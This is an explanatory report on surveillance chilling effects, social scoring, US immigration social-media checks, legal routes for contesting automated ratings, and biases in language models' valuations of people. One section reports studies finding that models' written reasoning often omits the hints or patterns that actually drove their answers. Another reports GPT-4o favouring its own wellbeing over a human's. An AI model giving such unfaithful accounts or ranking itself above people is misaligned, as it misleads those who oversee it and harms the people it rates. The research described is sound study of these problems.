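One method compares internet traffic before and after people learn that someone is watching. In *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016), Penney counted views of 48 Wikipedia articles related to terrorism before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by American intelligence agencies. Views fell by roughly 20% to 30%, depending on the comparison, and the trend changed from rising to falling. Articles on less sensitive subjects did not show the same drop.

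Traffic data records what people did, which is better than asking them, but it doesn't show why they did it. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 had probably raised interest in terrorism, so some of the fall in traffic may have been a return to normal.

Experiments can test whether feeling watched causes people to hold back, because researchers decide at random who is reminded of surveillance. For *Under Surveillance* (2016), Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded some of 255 participants that the government might monitor what they did online, then showed them all a made-up Facebook post about American air strikes. After the reminder, people who thought their opinion was unpopular were less willing to express it. Such experiments don't show how people behave when they could lose a job or a visa.

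Surveys can reach people who face such risks, but respondents may misremember or exaggerate. People who feel strongly are also more likely to answer. Court testimony gives the most detail about what someone gave up and why, and opposing lawyers can question it. But it covers only a few people, whom lawyers have chosen because their stories are strong.

### Experiments on being scored

In *Social Scoring Systems for Behavioral Regulation*, Loefflad, Chen and Grossklags tested a small social scoring system in a Munich laboratory in 2022. They analysed data from 148 people, mostly students, who played a game of trust in groups of four. In each round, the software paired the players and gave each 10 units of money. The first player chose how many units to send to the second, the software doubled them, and the second player chose how many to return. If the first player sent all 10, the second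 had 30 and could return 15, so that both ended with 15.

Some groups received only reminders to be fair. In the others, players began with 1,000 points and a grade of A, and lost points for returning less than the equal share. First players could look up their partner's grade before sending anything. Players with the opaque score saw their own grade but not their points, while those with the transparent score also saw their points and the range for each grade.

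| | Reminders only | Opaque score | Transparent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of money returned | 52% | 59% | 67% |
| Units sent, out of 10 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 7.9 |
| Average earnings per round | 13.1 | 13.4 | 15.0 |
| Gap between highest and lowest earners in a group | 4.0 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Drop in units sent to a partner graded C instead of A | – | 3.5 | 6.7 |

The transparent score made people more trusting and more trustworthy, but also much harsher towards anyone with a low grade. A player who receives almost nothing has almost nothing to return, and so has little chance to show that they have changed. Among players with the opaque score, those who had suffered more for a low grade tended to see the system as less effective and to feel that others trusted them less.

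Letting players see grades had the further benefit of largely removing ethnic differences in how much first players sent to their partners. In the groups with reminders only, first players who were Hispanic or of Asian-Pacific origin sent less than other first players. However, only about seven of the 148 participants were Hispanic. Players also influenced one another within their groups, so the experiment amounted to 39 separate tests, one per group, rather than 148.

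Other experiments have had mixed results on whether scores build trust. Ignat, Dang and Shalin (2019) found that showing people a trust score for their partner improved cooperation about as much as showing them who the partner was. But *Social credit scores reduce interpersonal cooperation and trust* reports that people trusted each other less and cooperated less when they could see social credit scores. Relevance may explain the difference. The Munich grades recorded how someone had behaved in the same game, whereas a social credit score can also reflect a person's status and conduct elsewhere.

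In an experiment reported in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, Bauer and Gill (2023) found that people who learned of an incorrect score began to behave as it predicted. An organisation that checked the score against their later behaviour would then wrongly conclude that it had been accurate.

These games measure compliance better than they measure chilling effects. The Munich score depended only on returning a fair share, so players had no unpopular opinion to suppress and no group to leave.

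### Social media checks on immigrants

People seeking visas, green cards or citizenship have something to lose when American immigration officials read their posts. U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which grants green cards and citizenship, requires applicants and the American citizens who sponsor them to list the social media accounts they have used in the past five years. The State Department, which issues visas, has its own checks. *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (Clayton and Jude, 2026), a brief by government lawyers, describes how these checks grew.

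In March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio told consulates to refer certain student and exchange applicants for a mandatory social media check. In a trial in May, officers were to ask people travelling to Harvard University to make their posts public, and to consider whether having a private account, or no account, affected their credibility. The department extended the checks to all student and exchange applicants in June, to skilled workers on H-1B visas and their dependents in December, and to further groups from 30 March 2026. Deleting an account is therefore not safe, because having none may look suspicious.

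USCIS has also widened the grounds for an unfavourable decision. It announced in April 2025 that it would consider antisemitic activity on social media, and in August that it would consider anti-American views. In their *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026), three trade unions suing the government (UAW, CWA and AFT) cite a New York Times report on guidance issued in March 2026. According to the report, training materials instruct officers to treat a history of supporting "anti-American views" as "overwhelmingly negative" in green card applications. One example given of an antisemitic or anti-American post was "Stop Israeli Terror in Palestine".

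Applicants for US citizenship must also show "good moral character", a long-standing legal requirement. In an August 2025 memorandum, USCIS told officers to look beyond the absence of wrongdoing and weigh community involvement, caring for relatives, education, steady work and taxes. Lawful conduct that falls short of local norms, such as habitual traffic offences, can count against an applicant. The Chinese city of Rongcheng rewarded and penalised similar behaviour, but published the points for each item.

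### How much of the checking uses AI

An officer makes the formal decision, but software may determine whose posts the officer sees. Citing a report by the news site Axios, the unions allege that a State Department initiative called "Catch and Revoke" includes AI-assisted reviews of tens of thousands of student visa holders' accounts. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which carries out deportations, wrote in its own justification for buying tools from the company Penlink that they extract information in ways that "would not be feasible through manual searches alone".

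The unions allege that the government watches all visa holders, about 55 million people. Clayton and Jude reply that the unions are treating separate programmes, run by different agencies with different technologies, as one. They also point out that the State Department would not have needed to extend its checks to H-1B applicants in December 2025 if it had already been checking everyone.

USCIS completed 12,502 individual social media checks in the 2025 financial year, a small number for an agency that handles millions of applications a year. But applicants cannot know whether they will be checked, and officials have encouraged them to assume they will be. USCIS posted in April 2025 that "EVERYONE should be on notice" and that its vetting never stops. In October 2025 the State Department revoked six people's visas over comments about the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk,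 and published examples of what they had written.

### The security case

States have wide powers to choose whom they admit, and an applicant who supports a terrorist group is unlikely to say so on a form, so public posts may be the only warning. In January 2025, President Trump signed an order that made it US policy to protect citizens from foreigners who plan attacks, threaten national security or "espouse hateful ideology". He issued a second order in response to what he called an "unprecedented wave" of antisemitic discrimination, vandalism and violence, especially on campuses.

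Rubio's March 2025 instructions were narrower than the public warnings. He cited two legal grounds for refusing a visa, connections to terrorism and an intention to break the law, and said that online posts might indicate either one. He also reminded consular officers that they may not revoke a visa on suspicion alone.

This is a good argument for looking at applicants' posts for signs of support for violence. It is a much weaker argument for counting a slogan about Israel, or hostility to American culture, against someone who already lives in the country. There is also little evidence that the checks find dangerous people. In 2017 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reviewed early trials and found that they lacked criteria for measuring whether they worked. Attackers are far rarer than benefit cheats, so even an accurate system would flag mostly harmless people.

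### What people say they stopped doing

The three unions suing the government are the United Auto Workers (UAW), which has about 120,000 members in higher education, the Communications Workers of America (CWA) and the American Federation of Teachers (AFT). They asked their members whether they knew about the surveillance and whether it had changed how they used social media. Clayton and Jude summarise the results.

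| Union | Knew of the surveillance | Of these, changed their social media use | Noncitizens who answered | Of these, changed their social media use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAW | 770 | 471 (61%) | 257 | 217 (84%) |
| CWA | 126 | 41 (33%) | 9 | 4 (44%) |
| AFT | 1,008 | 332 (33%) | 54 | 43 (80%) |

The changes most often concerned criticism of the Trump administration or of the Israeli government. Of the 844 people who reported a change, 580 had not identified themselves as noncitizens. Many of them were probably protecting someone else, since 122 AFT members said they feared drawing attention to international students they knew.

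The percentages can't be generalized to the unions' whole membership, because AFT received only 1,655 answers from its 1.8 million members, and members who had already deleted posts had more reason to reply. Still, hundreds of respondents said they held back. Some also skipped union rallies and meetings or turned down leadership roles.

University teachers gave more specific evidence in another case, brought in Massachusetts by the American Association of University Professors and others. According to the Associated Press, Nadje Al-Ali, a German green card holder and professor at Brown University, testified that she had cancelled research travel to Lebanon and Iraq after the arrests of pro-Palestinian activists. She had also dropped a planned article criticising Hamas from a feminist point of view. The government would hardly have objected to that argument, but she could not be sure how an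 official would read an article on the subject.

Not all of the arrests resulted from AI screening. Clayton and Jude note that none of the three green card holders in the unions' complaint came to officials' attention through surveillance technology or a screening programme. The fear may therefore come more from highly publicised arrests than from anything the software has found.

### The rulings so far

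American courts do not treat every chilling effect as an injury. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court held that people could not sue over army surveillance just because knowing about it made them hold back. They had to show a more concrete harm or threat. Clayton and Jude rely on this precedent and argue that the unions' anonymous witnesses face no imminent and credible threat.

The teachers overcame that objection. After a trial, Judge William Young ruled on 30 September 2025 that the State and Homeland Security departments had deliberately worked together to chill free speech. He found that the evidence met a higher standard of proof than the law required.

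The trade unions' case is at an earlier stage. They filed it in New York on 16 October 2025, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a database of court cases. In May the U.S. government (2026) repeated its argument that the order the unions want would interfere with administering immigration law. EFF (2026), a digital rights group that represents the unions, announced that on 1 October Judge Alvin Hellerstein had let the case proceed. He was deciding whether the court could hear the claims, not whether the surveillance was unlawful.

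A separate policy targeted people for their work. Officers screened visa applicants' CVs and public profiles for jobs such as fact-checking, content moderation and misinformation research (*Judge halts visa denials tied to social media work*, 2026). On 14 July 2026 Judge James Boasberg temporarily blocked the policy because it probably violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute (2026), which helped to bring the case. In California, a federal court allowed a suit by Stanford University's student newspaper and two foreign students to continue (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss*).

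The government won on one important point in 2026, when a federal appeals court held that a lower court could not hear a free speech challenge by Mahmoud Khalil, a pro-Palestinian activist, to his detention and deportation. Such claims must first go through the immigration courts. The risk of deportation over a post keeps people quiet, but under this ruling they may have to wait until the government tries to deport them before they can challenge it.

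### Whether scoring makes people behave better

Scores can improve behaviour when they measure something narrow that people can control. In *Sensor Data and Behavioral Tracking* (2019), Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu studied American drivers who let an insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. The drivers cut their hard braking by about 21% over six months, though they did not drive less. They had volunteered, so others might respond less. China's courts have also got some debtors to pay. Approval of social credit in surveys, however, is weak evidence that it improves conduct.

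How much harm accompanies these gains depends on what else people give up. A driver who brakes more gently gives up nothing that society needs, but a teacher who abandons an article also deprives its readers. People may also give up things they were only trying out, such as reading about an unfamiliar movement or attending one meeting. These are easy to abandon because people don't know whether they will be worthwhile but do know they could be penalized for them.

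*Digital Dystopia*, a theoretical paper by the economist Jean Tirole, identifies when scoring helps. Publishing a score makes people care more about their image, and so behave better towards others. This is most useful when good conduct matters a lot to other people, or when strangers deal with each other briefly and have no other way to build trust. When good conduct does little for others and people already know each other well, scoring makes them put too much effort into looking good and leaves society worse off.

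Tirole also shows how a government can use the part of a score that people value to control other parts of their lives. If one score combines reliability in business with political opinions, a shopkeeper who needs customers' trust has to watch what she says about the government. Suining County, in the Chinese province of Jiangsu, reportedly moved towards this by deducting points from residents who petitioned officials. If the score left out opinions and associations, the shopkeeper would still have an incentive to deal honestly, but she could criticise the government without lowering her score.

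## Contesting a score: access, explanation and correction

People who cannot challenge a score can only adapt to it, by keeping quiet or by gaming it. Challenging a score takes five steps, each of which usually depends on the one before: learning that the score exists, seeing the data behind it, understanding the reasons for it, correcting any errors, and getting the resulting decision changed.

In an invented example, Dana Weiss applies for a warehouse planner job at a logistics firm. The firm uses a vendor's software to rate applicants from 0 to 5, and its recruiters open only applications rated 3 or higher. Dana spent four years in her last job, but the software misread the dates on her CV and recorded four months. The software gives her a 2 and labels her "unreliable", so nobody opens her application. A week later she gets an email thanking her for her interest.

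### When producing a score is a decision

For people in the EU who want to contest a score, the main protection is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It bars organisations from making solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless a contract makes the decision necessary, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed to it. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

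The vendor could reply that it decides nothing, because it only sends a number to the logistics firm. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, used this argument after a bank refused a woman a loan because of her score. SCHUFA had told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weights secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, rejected the argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. Its reasoning runs roughly as follows:

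1. The word "decision" in Article 22 is broad enough to cover calculating the probability that someone will pay.
2. SCHUFA's software calculated that probability without human involvement.
3. A low score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so the score itself significantly affected the applicant.
4. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, applicants would lose protection, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not have to.

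Under the CJEU's ruling, a credit bureau makes an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on its score to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The law firm Bristows writes in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the court read Article 22 as banning such decisions in principle, even if nobody invokes it. According to Michalsons, another law firm, the CJEU left it to the German court to decide whether a national exemption for credit scoring applied.

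Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law website, points out that the bank's reliance on the score was a finding of fact. Dana would need a similar finding about the logistics firm. Its cutoff of 3 would be excellent evidence, but only the firm and the vendor know about it. The judgment also gives no percentage that separates strong reliance from weak, so a firm that interviews a few low-rated applicants each year could argue that the ruling doesn't apply to it.

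In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The new text would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. It would also allow automation as "necessary" for a contract even when a human could have made the decision. An employer with 2,000 applicants would then find it easier to justify automatic rejections, although applicants could still ask for human review. Until the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree to the change, the existing text and the SCHUFA ruling apply.

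### When a rating is a consumer report

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. Dana's best hope there is the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which covers much more than credit. Its sponsor, Senator William Proxmire, worried about companies such as one that kept files on 45 million people, with details of their drinking, marital quarrels and adultery, gathered mostly by talking to neighbours. The Act therefore defines a "consumer report" to include information on someone's character, reputation, personal characteristics or "mode of living" that a reporting agency supplies for decisions about credit, insurance or jobs.

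The complaint in *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc* sets out the resulting duties. The agency must follow reasonable procedures to make its reports as accurate as possible, show people their files and sources on request, and investigate what they dispute. An employer must tell applicants in a separate document that it will obtain a report and get their permission. Before rejecting anyone because of the report, it must send them a copy. The Act protects Dana only if her rating is a consumer report. In that case, she should hear about it twice before the rejection, first when the employer asks her permission and again when it sends her the copy.

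Two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, are asking a court to settle that question for Eightfold's ratings. They sued in California on 20 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026). Kistler has worked in product and project management for about 19 years. In December 2025 she applied for two product manager jobs at PayPal through web pages with "eightfold.ai" in the address, and got no interview.

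Eightfold's Match Score runs from 0 to 5 in half-point steps. According to the complaint, the software first compares the wording of a CV with the job description. It then estimates, among other things, how much the applicant's skills overlap with those the job requires, which job titles the applicant may hold in future, and how likely the applicant is to join this kind of company. A final model, which Eightfold trained on tens of millions of past applications with known outcomes, combines these estimates into the score. The suit also alleges that the software describes applicants with terms such as "team player" and "introvert", according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026).

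The plaintiffs have to prove only that Eightfold produces consumer reports without following the rules, not that the score is biased or wrong. Eightfold denies the claim. In April 2026 it asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that the Act does not cover software that analyses what applicants provide for an employer's internal use (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). In July it added that it does not compile dossiers from third-party sources or sell reports (MLex, *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case*, 2026). *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still treated the question as open on 1 October.

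Whether the Act applies depends largely on where the data comes from. A program that reads only the CV Dana sent looks like the employer's own tool, while one that adds material from elsewhere looks more like the neighbourhood gossip that worried Proxmire. The complaint says Eightfold's privacy policy lists LinkedIn and GitHub, a code-sharing site, among the sources for candidate profiles. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance that a developer could fall under the Act if it used data from sources other than the employer receiving the score. The Trump administration withdrew that guidance in 2025, according to Built In, a technology news site, but the courts can still read the Act the same way.

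### Finding out and seeing the file

Dana's rejection email does not mention a rating, so she has little reason to ask for one. EU law requires organisations to tell people about automated decisions covered by Article 22, but the logistics firm can put this information in a privacy notice she scrolls past. In a 2019 Eurobarometer survey, 65% of Europeans had heard of their right to see the data an organisation holds on them, and 18% had used it. Only 41% had heard of their rights over automated decisions.

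The American suit *Mobley v. Workday* shows how hard it can be to prove that a score exists. More than 15,000 people have joined an age discrimination claim over Workday's recruitment software, and each must show that it "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that in November the company asked the judge to break up the group, saying there was no evidence that its AI had scored them. Workday says each employer decides which features to switch on, which may well be true, but applicants cannot see those settings.

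A New York City law requires employers to notify candidates at least ten business days before using an automated hiring tool, and to publish yearly bias audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 with audits and 13 with notices. Some of the others may not have used such tools, or may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs. Mills reports that state auditors called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, and that the city has issued real fines only since January 2026.

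A job applicant who suspects that a firm has rated her can ask it for her data under the GDPR, and the firm normally has a month to answer. The reply should include any label it gave her, such as "unreliable", as well as the dates on her CV, because a conclusion about her is also her personal data. In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act entitles people to see their files but does not require agencies to include "risk scores or predictors". The applicant could still see her rating if it was part of a report that the employer had to give her.

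### Getting the reasons

If the firm sends Dana her data and the number 2, she still doesn't know how one led to the other. The second leading EU case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. But *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was good. She asked for an explanation and did not get a proper one.

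In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU ruled that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used and how. According to the lawyer Thomas Helbing's summary, neither a complicated formula nor a full account of every step is sufficient. Dana could therefore reject a page of equations or a vague sentence about "relevant factors".

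Companies have a fair reason to keep some details secret, since a rival could copy a published formula and applicants could learn which words to put in their CVs. An Austrian law had treated trade secrecy as a reason to refuse access in most cases. The CJEU held that a company relying on trade secrets must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in access and decides how much the person may see. Antunes (2025), in *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring*, concludes that companies can no longer refuse access automatically by citing trade secrets. Trade secret claims can still delay access for longer than a job applicant can wait.

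The right to an explanation of a score applies to automated decisions, so an employer can try to avoid it by claiming that a recruiter makes the hiring decision. US federal law requires lenders to give people the main reasons for refusing credit, but it places no such duty on employers.

### What would have changed the score

A counterfactual explanation tells someone what change in their data would have led to a different result. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed the idea in 2017 as a way to give people reasons without publishing the formula. The CJEU mentioned it with approval in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* as one way a company might make its explanation clear enough.

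Dana's rating could come from a simple formula such as this one.

| Item | Points available | On Dana's file | In fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting points | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Time in last job | 0.5 per full year, up to 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Certificate in planning software | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Degree in logistics | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 2 | 4 |

Suppose a job applicant has a score of 2 and needs a 3 to reach a recruiter. The vendor could truthfully tell her, "You would have scored 3 if you had spent two years in your last job." She spent four years there, so she would spot the mistake at once. But the vendor could just as truthfully say, "You would have scored 3 if you had a degree in logistics." She wouldn't learn about the mistake from that explanation, and might spend three years studying for a point she should already have.

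Every rejected applicant has several such explanations, and the company usually chooses among them. Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan described this power in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020) and pointed out that changing one fact often changes others. If Dana leaves work to study, for example, she may gain a point for the degree but lose some for time in her last job. The advice can also go out of date when the vendor retrains its model. A better rule for finding errors would give people every recorded fact that lowered their score, including those they couldn't change.

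### Why a language model's reasons may not be the real ones

A language model can easily give Dana fluent reasons for a rating, but these are generated text, just like the rating. A short stay in a job would sound like a plausible reason for a 2 out of 5, even if the rating was mainly due to something else, such as Dana's postcode.

Researchers have tested whether models' explanations reveal what influenced their answers by introducing a known influence. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models example questions whose right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In a 2025 study, Anthropic gave models hints to the answers to test questions and counted how often their written reasoning mentioned a hint they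 had used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%.

Newer models may do better, and written reasons can still help because they often contain a factual claim that someone can check. If the explanation mentions "only four months in her last job", Dana has found her error. But to learn which facts affected the rating, an auditor should change one at a time, as the reporters did with Rotterdam's welfare score, and compare the average ratings over many runs. An applicant can't run this test without access to the model and the employer's exact instructions.

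### Correcting a fact and correcting a verdict

Dana's employment dates are the easiest thing to put right. The GDPR lets her have inaccurate data corrected, and she can prove the dates with a letter from her old employer. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an agency generally has 30 days to investigate a dispute.

Credit reports show that correction can work when people check them. In a 2012 study, America's Federal Trade Commission helped 1,001 people check their reports. About 26% found an error that might matter, and 21% got a bureau to change something. For 5%, the change was big enough to move them into a better risk category. But a bureau may just repeat the creditor's version. Orrick's *District court allows consumer credit reporting lawsuit to proceed* (2026) describes a woman whose credit report allegedly kept showing a growing debt after her card company credited the late fees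 and interest back to her. She says the bureaus did not properly investigate her disputes, and in January 2026 a federal court refused to dismiss her case.

The label "unreliable" is much harder to correct. A bank statement can disprove a default, which has a date and an amount, but no single document can disprove a claim about Dana's character. If she shows that she never missed a shift in four years, the vendor can answer that reliability also means meeting deadlines. If the label stands for a probability, even a perfect record does not contradict it. Suppose 30% of people with her profile leave within a year. Dana's four years in the job are consistent with that figure, because the other 70% stay longer than a year.

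EU law gives people only limited help in contesting a score. In a 2017 case brought by Peter Nowak, an Irish trainee accountant who had failed an exam, the CJEU held that an examiner's comments are the candidate's personal data. But its examples of inaccuracy were narrow, such as mixed-up exam papers or comments that did not record the examiner's real opinion. By that reasoning, the label "unreliable" could count as accurate data if it correctly records what the software concluded, even if the conclusion is unfair. American law lets people add a short statement to a disputed file, but recruiters who don't open the file won't see it.

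An organisation could make a verdict such as "unreliable" contestable by stating the evidence behind it. A job applicant can refute a specific claim such as "left her last job after four months". An employer that needs to know about her punctuality could ask her last manager how often she was late, and let her see the answer. If a vendor cannot name any fact that would lead it to withdraw the label "unreliable", the employer has no good reason to rely on that label.

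### Getting a human to change the decision

Correcting the rating does not automatically reopen the application. Where Article 22 allows an automated decision because of a contract or consent, Dana can ask for a human to review it. How much the review helps depends on what the reviewer knows and is free to do.

The Dutch data protection authority set a demanding standard for reviewers in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), its advice to the finance ministry on software that selects tax returns for checking. Reviewers must be able to judge whether the software was right to select a particular person, which requires knowing how the process works and how it shapes the final decision. They must also step in before the person feels the consequences. The regulator accepts some automatic selection, since an ordinary light check does not usually affect someone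 significantly. Effects are more serious when they last, recur or carry over into other settings, and automatically storing or sharing a risk flag for other uses will often have such an effect.

In a 2025 letter to parliament, *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens*, the Dutch junior justice minister (Staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid) drew the same lesson from the SCHUFA ruling, that human involvement is not enough unless it is meaningful. A recruiter who clicks "reject" on seeing a score of 2 would fail this test, but one who knows that the software sometimes misreads dates and checks the CV could pass it. Ratings from a large language model are a harder case because even the model's developer may not be able to explain how it reached a particular rating.

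Reviewers often leave scores unchanged. From 2014, Polish job centres used a questionnaire and an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Jędrzej Niklas and colleagues reported in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015) that staff could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in 100. Staff had little time for each case and worried about having to justify a change, though the low rate could also mean that the scores were good. In a 2025 hiring experiment with 528 people, Kyra Wilson and colleagues found that when AI recommendations strongly favoured candidates of one race, participants followed them up to about 90% of the time.

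Reviewers do better when they have information that the software lacks. A technical fault once gave staff at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, wrong risk scores for some families. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that the staff, who also had the caller's account and other records, were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones. Dana's reviewer would have a similar advantage after reading her old employer's letter, but a reviewer who only reread the software's summary would probably repeat its mistake.

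An employer may hire somebody else before anyone reads an applicant's letter contesting her score. The Fair Credit Reporting Act is meant to prevent this by requiring employers to send applicants the report before rejecting them, but it does not say how long employers must wait, and they may still reject an applicant after she corrects the report. An applicant who proves a wilful breach could claim $100 to $1,000 or her actual losses, and possibly punitive damages, but the Act would not entitle her to an interview.

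## How language models themselves rate people

If the logistics firm had asked a general-purpose language model to rate Dana Weiss, correcting the dates on her CV might not have removed everything that counted against her. In a points table like Ines Moreau's, somebody chose each item and an auditor can read its weight. A language model learns associations between kinds of people and good or bad qualities in training. These can affect any rating it gives, even though the firm did not choose them and the model's developer may not know about them.

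### Exchange rates between lives

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to measure such valuations. The researchers asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times and swapped the order of the options, because some models always pick the same letter when they have no preference.

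They then gave each outcome a utility, a number for how strongly a model's choices favour it. The utility of an outcome varies around an average μ with variance σ², which gives:

chance of choosing x over y = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value, so two outcomes with the same average give 50%. If the fitted utilities also predict choices that the researchers held back, the model's choices are coherent. The fit improved with model size, and for the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a loop, in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A.

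To compare lives, the researchers varied how many people from each group an outcome would save, and fitted a curve for each group:

utility of N lives = a × ln(N) + b

The exchange rate is the number of lives in one group that have the same utility as one life in another. GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about 10 American lives, and one atheist life about 10 Christian lives. They also ranked American lives below Chinese lives, and Chinese lives below Pakistani lives. The researchers compared particular individuals in the same way, using years of healthy life. GPT-4o's choices favoured its own wellbeing over that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI systems over that of some people. When asked directly, the model may deny preferring one country's people to another's.

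These are rankings of worth in the strict sense, because the questions about lives mention nothing that the people have done. But a tenfold exchange rate can come from a milder preference than it suggests. In an invented example, a is 0.5 for two countries, every variance is 1, and saving one person in the first country has a utility 1.15 higher than saving one in the second. Saving ten people instead of one also adds 0.5 × ln(10) = 1.15, so the exchange rate is 10 to 1. The model would choose the first country in about 79% of one-for-one choices, which is still a serious bias.

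### How the task changes the ranking

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether such rankings hold when a model is doing a writing task. They presented the choices within four tasks (a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video blog script) and as direct questions. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, could reason briefly before choosing. Each made 122,500 choices, comparing every pair of 50 outcomes 20 times in each of the five contexts.

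The broad order of outcomes hardly changed between contexts. Rankings correlated at 0.96 on average, since models nearly always put saving a life above receiving money, and receiving money above owing it. But about 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and for the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. In school essays, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing a death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in video scripts and for none in the other contexts.

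In a second experiment, the models compared 15 countries on questions such as which has "cooler people", both by answering directly and through other tasks such as writing video scripts. Changing the task significantly shifted one Llama model's answers in 37% of comparisons, while rewording the question did so in 10%. All five models leaned more towards poorer countries in video scripts and more towards richer ones when answering directly, which is the format earlier studies had used.

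The reply undermines any single figure for how much a model values a life, but not the finding that models' choices treat groups unequally. Even if a rate of ten to one shrank by a factor of 2.47, it would still be about four to one. Trhlik and colleagues did not retest GPT-4o, but Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the original method on seven newer models. Utilities fitted to some of the models' choices predicted 93% of the remaining choices between lives of people of different nationalities, and 99% for different religions.

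*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) raises a different doubt, about whether models' values are coherent. It turns each outcome into a series of seven versions, from worst to best, and has models choose between each version and the same unrelated outcomes. A model with coherent values should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. GPT-5.4 met this standard in 41% of the series, or 59% when it could reason first. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54% and 74%, so coherence did not always increase with size. The test is strict, since a model fails a whole series if it chooses a better version even slightly less often than a worse one. It also leaves out outcomes that differ only in quantity.

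A letting agency can't learn much about how a model rates tenants by asking it abstract questions. The agency would have to test the model on tenants' files, with the same instructions it gives the model in practice.

### Whom models trust

Some experiments more closely resemble the decisions lenders and employers make. In *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans* (2025), Lerman and Dover had five models from OpenAI and Google rate a manager and decide how much to lend a business owner, how much to donate to a charity's founder, how many days to travel with a guide and how many hours to leave children with a babysitter. They varied how each person was described in competence, benevolence, integrity, age, gender and religion. They ran 43,200 simulations and put the same scenarios to 1,000 people.

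Models' and people's ratings of trustworthiness mostly depended on the same qualities, but the models' ratings changed more. Describing a manager as competent raised the models' ratings by 3.58 points on average, compared with 1.57 for people's. People who rated someone as competent also tended to rate them as kind and honest, whereas the models' ratings of these qualities were less closely linked.

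The models also reacted to facts that should not matter, mainly when money was involved. Most models recommended lending about $5,000 more to a man than to a woman. Jewish borrowers got roughly $2,000 to $14,000 more than Christian ones, depending on the model, and in the donation scenario, being 60 instead of 20 raised the amount by up to $1,700. The human participants showed weaker and less consistent biases. However, with only about 200 people per scenario, the study could have missed some human biases, and repeated runs of one model will give more similar answers than 200 different people. The models' consistency is still a risk, because a single model can apply the same prejudice to every applicant, whereas the prejudices of fifty loan officers may partly cancel out.

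*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) measures trust with a game that has a known right answer. A model must work out whether coloured chips come from a mostly red urn or a mostly blue one. It sees one chip, and another participant reports the colour of a second. The participant tells the truth 80% of the time, but the model isn't given this figure and must rate the participant's reliability from 0 to 1. At 0.5 the report is worthless, because it is as likely to be false as true.

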